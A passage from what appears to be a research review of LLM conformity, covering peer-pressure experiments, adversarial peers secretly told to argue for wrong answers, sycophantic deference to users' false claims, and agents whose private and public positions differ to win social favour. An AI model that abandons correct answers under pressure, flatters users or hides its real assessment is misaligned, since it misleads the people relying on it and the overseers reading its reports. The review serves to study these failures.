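An ally from the majority's group made no difference. When the ally came from the opposite group, the model leaned further towards its own group, whether that group was right or wrong. This was harmful when the model's group was wrong. For example, one human giving the right answer among six mistaken AI assistants raised conformity from 17.4% to 20.0%. Soffer and colleagues think such an ally draws attention to the boundary between the groups. When all seven peers carry the same label, the model can't use it to choose among them, but with one outsider it can.

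### Reasoning before the answer

Asking models to explain their reasoning before answering halved conformity to unlabelled peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%. It also removed most of the harm done by allies from the other group. When models explained their reasoning first, having one human among the mistaken AI assistants slightly lowered conformity, from 8.1% to 6.9%.

Soffer and colleagues conclude that the majority's group largely stops mattering once models reason. They base this on comparisons with unlabelled peers, where the average differences are no longer significant. But comparing the two groups directly still gives 8.1% for the model's own group and 5.6% for the other, a significant difference (p = 0.001). Reasoning reduced the bias from 9.1 to 2.4 percentage points, and only the gap between AI and human peers became too small to detect.

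Other ways of making a model reconsider its answer have worked less reliably. Double-checking gives a model another chance to find its error, but also to give in to the group. When Weng and colleagues asked models to double-check their answers, Llama 3 70B's conformity rate in the Trust setting fell from 44.4% to 22.8%, but Qwen2 72B's rose from 30.5% to 45.0%.

### The same answer without a speaker

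All these prompts contain both an answer and participants who give it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) separates their effects by removing the participants. Six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered a question, then saw six lines that each read "The answer is B", where B was wrong, and answered again. The models changed 66.5% of their correct answers. When the lines began with "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on, the models changed 57.4%.

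Asking the models to double-check changed only 10.3% of correct answers, and naming an option that didn't exist changed 15.2%. So the models were reacting more to a possible answer in the prompt than to being asked twice. Hu and Qu recommend that every conformity experiment first measure this speaker-free rate and count only the increase above it as the effect of a source.

A model could still read the bare lines as a claim by whoever is asking the question. That would explain why, in a separate test on two of the models, a single bare line changed 91.6% of correct answers, while a line from one named person changed 51.3%. But Hu and Qu also put the wrong answer in a corrupted log, which nobody seemed to be vouching for, and models still changed 67.7% of their correct answers. This makes it less convincing that the whole effect comes from models attributing the lines to the questioner.

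Soffer and colleagues had no such control, so nobody knows how much of their 13.3% depends on there being any participants. Their group effects are better supported, because the prompts with a Blue majority and a Green majority each contain the same wrong answer seven times, so only the labels can explain the gap between 16.4% and 4.2%.

### Human experts, friends and other AIs

In the trust game, most models sent more money to a partner described as human than to one described as an LLM agent. Results from conformity experiments seem to conflict on whether models favour humans. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found that human experts influenced models far more than other LLMs did, while Soffer and colleagues found that models followed AI peers more than human ones.

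Bajaj and Tiganj gave four models yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, general reasoning and morality. The prompt added that the user had asked nine domain experts, friends or other LLMs, and that all nine had given the same answer, such as "no". The group's answer was right half the time. When it was wrong, the models gave the same answer at the following rates.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine LLMs |
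|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| General reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Morality | 63.9% | 38.7% |

These figures include questions the model would have got wrong alone, so only the differences between the columns are informative. The rates for friends were within two points of those for LLMs, so the experts' greater influence came from the word "expert" rather than from being human.

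In a second test, one human and one LLM gave opposite answers. Models seldom changed their answer, but when they did, they sided with a human expert over the LLM 81% to 95% of the time. If the human was a friend, they sided with the LLM 60% to 72% of the time. Like the friends, Soffer and colleagues' human participants had no stated expertise, so most of the disagreement between the two studies disappears when the human is a friend rather than an expert.

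The result from Bellina and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the others. Their models followed scientists and judges more than unnamed participants, as expected, but followed "chatbots" less. The choice of models is unlikely to explain the difference from Soffer and colleagues' result, because both studies used Qwen2.5 and Gemma models. The tasks might explain it, since chatbots may be bad at judging pictures and a model could reasonably give their answers less weight.

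The prompt's wording is probably more important. Soffer and colleagues told each model that it was an AI and that some participants were AI assistants "like you". Bellina and colleagues only replaced the word "participants" with "chatbots", and Bajaj and Tiganj did not assign the model to a group. AI peers were more influential than unnamed ones only when the prompt said that the model was one of them. A proper test would give the same models the same questions and separately vary whether the peers are human, whether they are experts, and whether the model is told that it shares their group.

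A credential can make models conform more to their peers even when it is irrelevant to the question. Soffer and colleagues labelled AI peers as either safety-aligned or safety-audited, or as lacking that status. Safety training has little bearing on whether a system can answer a science question. Yet when models were told nothing about their own status, they conformed to a wrong majority 19.6% of the time if it had the credential and 6.2% if it did not. The highest rate in the experiment, 35.8%, came when the model and the wrong majority had the credential and the one correct peer lacked it.

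### Peers who argue for the wrong answer

Peers in real systems usually explain their answers, and these explanations can mislead too. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads the answers and reasons of five live peers before making a decision for a user. The experimenters secretly instruct anywhere from zero to five of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. The questions cover social stereotypes, academic subjects and the choice of software tools.

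Most models withstood one or two such adversaries, but their accuracy collapsed with three. With five, Gemma 3 12B scored below 10%. A reasoning model in the deciding role was similarly vulnerable. Ko and colleagues measure accuracy rather than changes of answer, so their figures can't be compared directly with the conformity rates above.

Another experiment tested what the researchers call perceived expertise. A larger or smaller model played the adversaries, who had no titles, on the assumption that the agent would infer expertise from the quality of their writing. Three Qwen2.5 14B adversaries misled a 7B agent more often than three 7B adversaries did. The agent may have deferred to apparent experts, but the 14B model may just as well have written better arguments. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the text the same and changing only the name of the model that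 supposedly wrote it.

Longer arguments also reduced accuracy more. When a single adversary wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on the stereotype questions fell by 3 to 4 points. The 14B model's accuracy fell by about 10 points when the question contained enough information to answer it, and barely fell when it did not. Three paragraphs can hold more false evidence than one sentence, so length itself may not be the cause. Padding a one-sentence argument with empty phrases would test this.

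Finally, Ko and colleagues told three adversaries to stress their credibility, use logic or appeal to emotion. These styles did no additional harm to the 7B model and sometimes helped it. The 14B model became easier to mislead on academic questions when the adversaries stressed credibility or used logic. On stereotype questions that didn't give enough information to answer, all three styles lowered its score, by up to 7 points. Stronger models may be easier to mislead this way because they follow arguments more closely, including bad ones.

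### When following the majority is rational

An agent that disagrees with a unanimous group should follow it if the group is more likely to be right. Let a be the probability that the agent's own answer is right, g the probability that the group's is, and b the probability that both are. Following the group gains a correct answer with probability g − b, when only the group is right, and loses one with probability a − b, when only the agent is. It therefore pays whenever

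g − b > a − b, or simply g > a

This holds even if the agent and the group tend to make the same mistakes. Peers who copy each other make g lower than their number suggests.

Suppose an agent is right on 70% of questions and the group on 80%. If the agent always follows the group, its accuracy rises to 80%. Soffer and colleagues would measure its conformity rate as 100%, because they score only questions where the agent was right and the group was wrong. An agent that always ignored the group would have a conformity rate of 0% and stay at 70% accuracy. Their measure would make the less accurate agent look better, and adding more trials with wrong majorities would not correct that.

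Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested right majorities as well as wrong ones in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. Four open-weight models answered a question, saw six peers' answers and answered again.

| Model | Correct answers lost to six wrong peers | Errors corrected with six right peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
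| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% |

Qwen follows nearly every group and Gemma almost none, so neither shows much judgement. A test with only wrong majorities would make Gemma look like the best model and Qwen like the worst, but Qwen would do better than Gemma in a group that was usually right.

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with a divided group of peers, six wrong peers raised the rate at which models abandoned correct answers by 47.3 points, while six right peers raised the rate at which they corrected wrong ones by only 18.8. But the right answer already had the most votes in the divided group, because three peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. This baseline leaves more room for wrong peers to do harm than for right peers to help.

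The later experiment by Hu and Qu used the same pool of questions and a better baseline, in which the models were asked to double-check their answers. Compared with that baseline, seeing answers attributed to six numbered people made the models abandon correct answers 47.1 points more often and correct wrong ones 47.9 points more often. These models therefore seem to be about as easy to correct as to mislead.

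Reasoning doesn't clearly improve a model's judgement of when to follow others. Qu and colleagues found that neither chain-of-thought reasoning nor a request to reflect reliably stopped models from abandoning correct answers while still letting them accept useful corrections. Reflection made models less willing to change their answers in general. The fall from 13.3% to 6.7% in Soffer and colleagues' experiment could therefore be partly due to models becoming less willing to accept good advice.

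The rates in the table are also far higher than Soffer and colleagues found for the same models: Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B all stayed at or below 16.9%. One difference is that Qu and colleagues left the model's first answer in the conversation. Writing down their judgements made Deutsch and Gerard's students conform less, but a visible first answer evidently didn't stop Qwen or Llama from often conforming. The wording and scoring also differ between the two LLM experiments, so comparing them can't show whether seeing the first answer made the models conform more or less.

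Soffer and colleagues advise developers to have every agent commit to an answer before it sees the others' answers, and to combine those answers before any discussion begins. The advice still makes sense if agents later change their answers, as long as the system counts the ones they gave before the discussion.

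## Conformity when there is no right answer

Peers' answers to a science question are evidence about the right answer, so it is hard to tell whether a model that follows them is also trying to fit in. Bito and colleagues avoid this problem with a vote between apples and bananas, where neither is the right answer. The model plays one of 20 people in a meeting that decides by majority vote. It is assigned a preference for one fruit, and the peers it has heard from favour the other.

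### A named ballot, a performance review and a lasting team

The experimenters then vary a sentence or two about the situation.

| What varies | One version | Opposite version |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot | The whole group can see each person's name and vote | The vote is secret |
| Evaluation | The vote will count in a performance review | The vote will not count |
| Relationship | The peers are regular teammates and will remain so | The peers are temporary and will not work with the agent again |
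| Peers' knowledge | The peers have seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting | The peers have not seen the room |

Bito and colleagues add the evaluation and relationship sentences to a named ballot, to see whether lasting consequences strengthen the effect of being seen. The last row tests informational influence, since somebody who has seen the room has a better idea of which fruit would suit it. The measure of normative influence is a subtraction:

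normative influence = conformity rate with a named ballot − conformity rate with a secret ballot

Even when there is no right answer, peers' opinions give an agent some information. The fruit is for the whole group, so the agent might reasonably vote for the one that others like. But this reason applies equally to secret and named ballots. If an agent followed its peers 40% of the time in secret and 70% under its own name, the 40% could have many causes, and Bito and colleagues would attribute the 30-point increase to being seen.

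The next table shows how the first version in each row changed conformity compared with the opposite version.

| Model | Named ballot | Evaluation | Lasting relationship | Informed peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| GPT-4o mini | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Gemini 2.5 | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| GPT-5.1 | Almost no change | Much higher | Higher | Higher |
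| Llama 3.1 70B | Higher | Higher | No clear increase | Higher |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No increase | No increase | No increase | No increase |

GPT-5.1 barely reacted to a named ballot but conformed much more when the vote would count in a performance review. A test that varied only the ballot would have missed this effect. The number of peers may matter too. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) found that models change their opinions sharply once disagreement passes a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini did so when only a minority disagreed. A test with a fixed number of peers could therefore find no conformity in one model and constant conformity in another.

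Llama 3.1 70B conformed every time with a named ballot and no mention of a performance review, so adding a review couldn't have raised its rate. Yet its rate was higher when it was told there would be a review than when it was told there wouldn't be one. If the number of peers was the same, telling the model there would be no review must have lowered conformity. The ballot comparison is similarly ambiguous, because a model might read "secret ballot" as an invitation to vote for its private preference. A version that doesn't mention secrecy or names would show which sentence changes the vote.

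The 120 votes per condition are also weaker evidence than 120 human votes. Bito and colleagues ran five of the six models with little or no randomness, so repeating a prompt mostly repeated the answer. Adding questions and wordings would have been more useful than adding repetitions.

### Popular speakers and green shirts

Bito and colleagues also tested whether a speaker has more influence when others have supported them before. They gave the model a made-up record of two discussions in which agent_57 speaks first, everyone quoted agrees, and its proposals win by 15 votes to 4 and 16 to 3. Agent_57 then says it prefers the fruit the model didn't favor. In the control version, a speaker who wasn't in the record states that preference instead.

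Four models followed the popular speaker more often: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama hadn't responded to any of the earlier changes. The record also helps predict which fruit will win, so the models may have followed the speaker for that reason rather than to please. They may also have continued a pattern, since every reply quoted in the record is an agreement. A record with the same votes but some quoted objections would help test whether they did.

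In another version, agent_57 had worn a green shirt, and the new speaker, agent_38, wore either green or yellow. Three models followed agent_38 more often when it wore green, one followed it more often when it wore yellow, and two never followed it. Bito and colleagues suggest that an irrelevant attribute can gain status by association, but the result could also be chance. If colour had no effect and each of the four models that followed agent_38 were equally likely to favour either shirt, at least three would favour green 31% of the time (5/16).

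### What a comparison of activations can show

A difference inside the model might distinguish the two kinds of influence better than votes do. Bito and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 70B's activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. For each layer l, they subtracted the activations under one version of the prompt from those under the opposite version:

Δhₗ = hₗ(with) − hₗ(without)

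Bito and colleagues calculated this difference once for the named and secret ballots and once for the informed and uninformed peers. They then compared the two differences by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The similarity was below zero up to about layer 25 and rose quickly in the last five layers, where the model prepares its output. They suggest that normative and informational conformity may have different internal mechanisms.

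However, the subtraction captures everything that differs between the prompts, including their topic. Sentences about ballots and sentences about wall colours would probably produce different activations even in a model that ignored both when voting. The experimenters could check this with pairs of sentences on other topics that don't affect the vote. If those pairs gave similar results, the original comparison would be weak evidence about conformity.

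Researchers can learn more by altering the model and seeing how its behavior changes. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) identified 1,000 weights that helped two small models defer to users' false claims, and set them to zero. The models deferred less, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources such as experts and textbooks. Their performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. When the researchers selected 1,000 weights using only examples with credible sources, about a third were also in the original set. Deferring to a user and learning from a source therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights. A similar test for the fruit vote would remove the weights behind the named-ballot effect and check whether the models still followed informed peers.

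### Conformity as weighing evidence

The rival account is that models treat what others say as evidence but sometimes give it the wrong weight. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the medical task, a model must decide between appendicitis and another illness, which are equally likely at first. It sees one symptom that points to the right illness 66.7% of the time, then the diagnoses of one to three human or AI clinicians, who are each right just as often as the symptom. The accuracy is 55% in a legal task and 70% in an investment task.

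Because the accuracies are known, Bayes' rule gives the correct confidence for every combination. If the symptom and one clinician favour appendicitis, for example, the odds are 2 × 2 = 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. When the correct confidence was 80%, the models' average was 77%. In the medical and legal tasks, their average confidence in the more likely option was always within four points of the correct figure.

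Zhong and colleagues then estimated how much weight the models gave each source. A weight of 1 means the models relied on a source as much as its stated accuracy justifies. The last column shows the accuracy implied by the weight they gave human advisers.

| Task | Stated accuracy | Weight of own clue | Weight of human adviser | Weight of AI adviser | Implied accuracy of human adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
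| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 58% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 65% |

In the legal task, where the evidence was weakest, the models gave advisers too much weight. The error was small, since they treated an adviser who was right 55% of the time as if it were right 58% of the time. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless call this "normative-like" and compare it to groupthink. The models may have adjusted too little for the stated accuracy, since they treated all advisers as more alike than they were. But that wouldn't explain why, in the legal task, they gave their own clue less weight than the advisers.

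Each accuracy appears in only one story, so differences between the stories, rather than uncertainty, may explain the result. For example, a model might discount a legal clue such as "lack of direct evidence" because of what it learned about trials in training. Using all three accuracies in all three stories would separate these effects. The experiment also didn't vary whether the advisers would see the decision, so it can't show that seeking their approval explains the conformity. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the models may just be imitating human decisions in the training data. They also note that the models gave human and AI advisers equal weight.

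### Confidence in one's own answer and a peer's

In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) measured GPT-4o mini's confidence in its answer as the probability it gave that option, then showed it one peer's answer and asked again. The model changed its answer most often when its confidence in its own answer was low and what they call its "perceived confidence" in the peer was high.

This second quantity is the probability the model assigned to the peer's answer before seeing the peer's response, so it measures how plausible the answer already seemed, not how confident the peer sounded. It can't be high when the model assigns a high probability to another answer, because the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model assigns 50% to its own answer and 40% to the peer's. Evidence that favours the peer's answer by 1.5 to 1 is enough to change its choice. If the probabilities are 90% and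 5%, the evidence has to favour the peer's answer by more than 18 to 1. The finding is therefore what we would expect from a model that weighs evidence.

The effects were largest on opinion questions. When a single peer chose the model's second most likely answer, GPT-4o mini switched on 61% of questions in one opinion survey and 69% in another, compared with 9% on school science questions. It still switched on more than half of the survey questions when the peer chose its least likely answer.

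On the two opinion surveys, GPT-4o mini followed a peer described as an employer slightly less often than one described as an employee (71% against 74%, and 77% against 79%). On a broad set of factual questions, it followed the employer more often (57% against 53%). These differences are small, but they don't suggest that the model is more likely to adopt an opinion when it comes from an employer.

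In groups, the model also changed its answer more often when the disagreeing peers' answers came first, although the information was the same. Weighing evidence therefore describes much of the model's behaviour, but an ideal statistician would not be influenced by the order.

Hu and Qu's results also support the informational account. They showed two small models six identical wrong answers and varied the stated source. The models changed 98.9% of their correct answers when the wrong ones were attributed to "a retrieved reference", 91.5% when they were attributed to "a person", and 52.0% when they were attributed to an "unrelated random string". The models responded most to what looked like evidence. But these were factual questions, and nobody rewarded the models for agreeing, so social pressure could still have some influence in the fruit vote.

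### What the added sentences imply

Asch told his students to match the lines, so those who yielded went against their instructions. Bito and colleagues tell the model only that its "task is to cast one vote". They don't tell it to vote for its assigned preference, so a vote for the other fruit doesn't go against its instructions. The model has to infer how the preference should affect its vote, and a sentence about names or reviews may change what it infers.

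Such a sentence can also change details the experimenters meant to hold constant, because a model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) describes this as a general problem with simulated experiments. A workplace that reviews people's votes on fruit may sound like one that values harmony, so a model could conform because it infers that agreement is expected. A model could also conform because it recognises the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which covers seven classic experiments with LLM agents, found that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. The fruit prompts don't name one, but a model could still recognise the set-up.

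*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) suggests that the effect of an objection depends on the role of the person making it. Models acted as auditors and estimated, for example, how much a manufacturer should set aside for unpaid bills. Someone then called the estimate too high or too low without giving new evidence. When that person was the partner in charge, the average estimate shifted significantly in nine of twelve model set-ups, which included GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models, compared with seven when it was a colleague of equal rank.

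The models gave way less when the partner hinted at a promotion, or the client's finance chief hinted at a job, than when the same person added an irrelevant remark of similar length. They often wrote that the hint threatened their independence. The hints also praised the model, which may explain some of the reduction. The performance review in the fruit vote had the opposite effect, whereas a general tendency to seek advancement should have made the models more compliant in both experiments. Both results fit better with the models following the norms of each role, that auditors should be independent and that colleagues choosing a fruit should get along, although the two experiments used different models.

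Wang argues that any influence on an LLM must be informational because an LLM has nothing to gain or lose. This assumes its conclusion, since a model could have learned to act as if approval mattered. A better argument for informational influence is that a reviewer at another firm moved the estimates about as much as a colleague did, which a wish for acceptance by one's own group can't easily explain.

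However, models don't follow every hint about what is expected of them. Cho and colleagues told GPT-4o mini either "Please be agreeable" or "Please be stubborn", and on factual questions it changed its answer 55% of the time in both cases. The same model conformed more in the fruit vote when the ballot was named, so that effect probably isn't just obedience to any suggestion that it should agree.

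Revealing identities can also make agents less willing to follow others. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), agents answered difficult science questions and then voted for the best answer. GPT-5 voted for its own answer 81.0% of the time when voting was anonymous and 88.4% when it was not. GPT-5 had produced its answer itself, whereas Bito and colleagues' agents were given preferences written by someone else.

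### A control that separates the explanations

Shapira and colleagues developed much of the necessary control for factual questions. They told four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, that a user believed a wrong answer. In one condition the user would see the model's reply, and in the other only a private grader would. Both prompts defined the same two codes for these conditions, A17 and B42, and differed only in which code was active. The researchers also swapped the codes' meanings so that neither code could cause the effect by itself.

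The user's belief shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both cases. To check that the models hadn't ignored the codes, the researchers added a choice between RELAY, which earned 0.8 points if the user saw the reply and nothing otherwise, and SAFE, which always earned 0.4. RELAY was therefore better only when the user would see the reply. In other versions SAFE was always better, so a model couldn't succeed by choosing RELAY whenever the user would see the reply.

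This doesn't rule out normative influence in the fruit vote, because Shapira and colleagues told the models that only correctness would affect their score. But the same method would work there. The experimenters would first ask a model many times, without peers, which of two options it prefers, and then instruct it to vote for that option. They would use codes to indicate whether nobody, an outside record-keeper or the peers will see its name and vote. The explanations predict different results:

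| Explanation | Record-keeper sees the vote | Peers see the vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model weighs the peers' opinions as evidence | Same as secret | Same as secret |
| Any named ballot is a cue to agree | More conformity | More conformity |
| The model acts to gain the peers' acceptance | Same as secret | More conformity |

Instructing the model to vote for its own preference makes clear what the vote is for. If the named-ballot effect disappears with this instruction, the original result probably came from an unclear task. If conformity still rises only when the peers can see the vote, the case for normative influence becomes much stronger.

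## Private dissent under public agreement in simulated groups

In the fruit vote, the peers really favoured the other fruit. YS simulated groups in which most members secretly share a view that differs from the group's public one, so an agent that goes along with the public view is deferring to a majority that doesn't exist.

In each simulation, 20 agents running on the same model discuss a policy. In the return-to-office scenario, the CEO has ordered everyone back five days a week, and the agents discuss the order in a staff meeting with HR present. YS gives 16 agents a private belief against the policy and four a belief in favour. The opponents are also told that most people seem to support the policy, and their goal is to share their thoughts "while fitting in". The supporters' goal is to share their genuine support.

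YS first asks every agent in private what it truly thinks. Eight randomly chosen agents then speak in each of two rounds, and each sees everything said before its turn. Next, a scripted speaker admits to serious concerns and asks, "Am I really the only one who feels this way?" Two more rounds follow, with ten speakers each.

The conformity rate is the share of opponents whose public statements are neutral or supportive. YS counts a scenario as pluralistic ignorance if this rate is above 50%, and as a cascade if open opposition rises by more than 30 percentage points after the scripted speaker's message. Each model ran through 100 scenarios.

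| Model | Conformity rate | Scenarios counted as pluralistic ignorance | Scenarios with a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64.2% | 69 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 83 | 15 |
| Qwen3 235B | 81.6% | 91 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 86.9% | 96 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5% | 92 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.9% | 100 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 96 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 93.7% | 100 | 0 |

GPT-4o's agents conformed readily, but their conformity fell from 87% to 58% after the open dissent. The Claude, Llama and Kimi agents hardly reacted to it.

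### Keywords and neutral remarks

YS scores statements by searching for opposing words such as "oppose", "concerns" and "harmful", and supportive ones such as "support", "reasonable" and "makes sense". A statement with no such words is scored as neutral, which counts as conformity. Colleagues would hear "Five days would be hard on people with long commutes, so could we try three?" as an objection, but it contains none of the example keywords in YS. The method could also mistake agreement for opposition, because "I understand the concerns, but let's give it a chance" contains "concerns".

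YS compared the keyword scorer with human judgements on 100 scenarios run with GPT-4o mini, and the two agreed 82% of the time. Conformity was 70.1% by the human judgements and 57.8% by the scorer, so the scorer understated conformity for this model. But GPT-4o mini is the most outspoken of the eight models, and the scorer's errors could be different for a model that criticises more indirectly.

In this check, both methods found cascades in 3% of scenarios, but the main results give 14% for the same model. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap between two sets of 100 scenarios, so the cascade rate may depend on some detail that differed between the runs.

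Conformity was 96% in scenarios about social relationships, 90% at work, 80% for technology and 78% for politics. YS suggests that agents react to the risk of damaging personal bonds. The scoring could also contribute, since people arguing about gun control are more likely to use words like "oppose" and "harmful" than people arguing about wedding costs. Having humans score every subject would show how much of the difference is real.

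The strength of the authority behind a policy had no consistent effect on conformity. YS used five levels of authority, from casual remarks by a few peers to an order from a CEO or government. Conformity was highest at the weakest level (88%) and lowest at the second weakest (80%). The effect of authority level was significant when all runs were pooled (p = 0.005), but not for six of the eight models when tested individually.

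YS concludes that agents respond to the presence of a norm and not to the authority behind it. However, GPT-5.4 wrote 90 of the 100 scenarios, with instructions to attach a social penalty to dissent at every level. In a middle-level scenario about phasing out petrol leaf blowers, the prompt includes a warning that opponents could look "anti-environment". If the casual remarks at the weakest level carry a similar threat, the five levels differ in who endorses the policy but only slightly in the social penalty for dissent.

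### Removing the pressure from the prompt

An agent told to fit in may just be following instructions. YS tested this by removing the sentence about what others seem to think, by replacing the fitting-in goal with a neutral one, and by doing both.

| Model | Full prompt | Without others' apparent views | Without the fitting-in goal | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 63% | 52% | 53% |
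| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 97% | 90% | 89% |
| Qwen3 235B | 82% | 77% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 84% | 65% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 72% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 90% | 84% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 94% | 92% | 94% | 92% |

Average conformity fell from 85% to 72% without either component. Because conformity still ranged from 52% to 92%, YS argues that it emerges from the interaction and not from the instructions. The result does show that most of the measured conformity occurs without an explicit goal of fitting in, although that goal accounts for a large part of Llama's conformity.

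It doesn't rule out an effect from the rest of the prompt. The agent's view still appears under the heading "your private belief", which a model could take as a request to keep it private. The description of the authority, written to make dissent risky, and the four supporters told to be enthusiastic apparently stay too.

DeepSeek's results are also odd, because its agents conformed 10 to 18 points more when they had less reason to fit in. Unless the instructions somehow made the agents conform less, the figures must contain errors or random variation about as large as many of the effects in the table.

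As a simple control, YS could apply the keyword scorer to the private answers that agents give before the discussion, for which there are no published results. If the scorer rates 30% of opponents as neutral or supportive even there, then about 30 points of the "conformity" come from the scoring or from a habit of hedging. Hu and Qu's speaker-free condition serves the same purpose in experiments on factual questions.

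### Private and public answers in the same turn

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) tests more cleanly whether agents hide their views. Two agents discuss for five rounds whether to promote someone, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. Their roles give them reasons to disagree, and the prompt doesn't tell them to agree, persuade or fit in. At every turn, each agent gives its position off the record and then in public. Only the public statement enters the conversation. The agent has to choose one of two labels each time, so a vague remark can't count as agreement.

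The first agent's public and private positions differed in 2.8% of turns when it had no further context. When the researchers added a past or future relationship that made agreeing with the second agent advantageous, such as support from a sponsor, the positions differed in 39.9% of turns. When the added context instead gave the agent more reason to keep to its role, the figure was 0.5%, so extra text alone didn't cause the increase.

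In the promotion scenario, one agent said off the record that it had gone along with the committee partly to honour its sponsor's influence, but still found the evidence insufficient. This looks much more like preference falsification than a neutral remark in YS's staff meeting does, because the agent took opposite positions in the same turn with the same information.

The gap varied widely across the ten models. With a past relationship, it was 92.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 60.0% for GPT-5.4 and 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it was 30.7% with a past relationship and zero with a future one. Each figure covers 75 turns from only 15 conversations in three scenarios, so the models' ranking might change with different scenarios.

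The experimenters didn't tell the agent how to respond to social pressure, but they did write that pressure into the prompt. A model may also treat "off the record" as a cue to reveal a hidden motive, as a character in a political drama would. For factual questions, *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examined models' internal activations instead of asking for a private answer. Huang and colleagues, however, found that agents adopted a persistent false claim in private but rarely endorsed it in public.

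### What agents think the others believe

Pluralistic ignorance also requires group members to misjudge each other's private views. YS tested this with three models by asking opponents of the policy, after the discussion, what percentage of the group privately opposed it. The correct answer was 80%.

| Model | Average estimate | Opponents who estimated less than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.1% | 15.1% |
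| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 58.1% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 41.7% | 0.1% |

All three averages are too low, but only GPT-4o clearly fits the definition of pluralistic ignorance. About 85% of GPT-4o mini's agents thought that at least half the group opposed the policy, so most didn't believe they were in the minority. YS still counts 69 of this model's 100 scenarios as pluralistic ignorance. Those agents conformed while roughly aware of the group's real opinion, which is closer to ordinary compliance.

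YS reports that 99.9% of Kimi's agents estimated 50% or more, and that their average estimate was 41.7%. These figures can't both be right, because the first implies an average of at least 49.95%. Until YS corrects one of them, it is unclear whether Kimi's agents misjudged the majority.

The source of the misjudgements is also unclear. YS says that agents infer a false consensus from the discussion, but the standard prompt already includes the statement that most people seem to support the policy. Removing that statement and asking for the estimate both before and after the discussion would separate the effect of the discussion from that of the prompt.

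### Changing the dissenter's message

YS also tested two other messages on four of the models. In the moderate version, the speaker says they have talked privately with several people who share the concerns. In the strong version, the speaker reports an anonymous poll in which 80% of the group opposed the policy. The table gives the share of scenarios with a cascade.

| Message | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Kimi K2.7 |
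|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal concerns | 14% | 48% | 9% | 0% |
| Several others agree | 10% | 64% | 47% | 0% |
| Poll shows 80% opposed | 8% | 25% | 36% | 0% |

Having the speaker mention some allies raised Llama's cascade rate from 9% to 47% but did not change Kimi's. Llama's low rate in the main experiment therefore reflects the particular message used there as much as the stability of the norm.

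The poll should have been the most effective message, since it corrects the mistaken belief that is supposed to keep agents quiet. YS suggests that agents respond more to social signals than to statistics. They may also doubt a poll they don't remember taking, or start discussing the poll itself in words that the scorer treats as neutral. Posting the real results of the private probe under the experimenters' name would be a fairer test.

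The cascade rate also depends on how a cascade is defined, which here is a 30-point rise in opposition. A rise from 5% to 36% counts, although most opponents still conform, while a rise from 40% to 69% doesn't. The average cascade rate across the eight models is 16% with this threshold, 35% with a threshold of 10 points, and 5% with a threshold of 50 points.

### Whether people would abandon the norm sooner

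YS concludes that LLM simulations may make social norms look too stable. The argument relies on Kuran's account of sudden political change and on studies in which people changed their behaviour after learning what others really thought. But famous revolutions are a biased sample, because historians rarely record a norm that everybody dislikes and nobody challenges. YS also didn't run the same meeting with people, and a real employee who heard one colleague object to the CEO's order might well stay quiet for the next 20 remarks.

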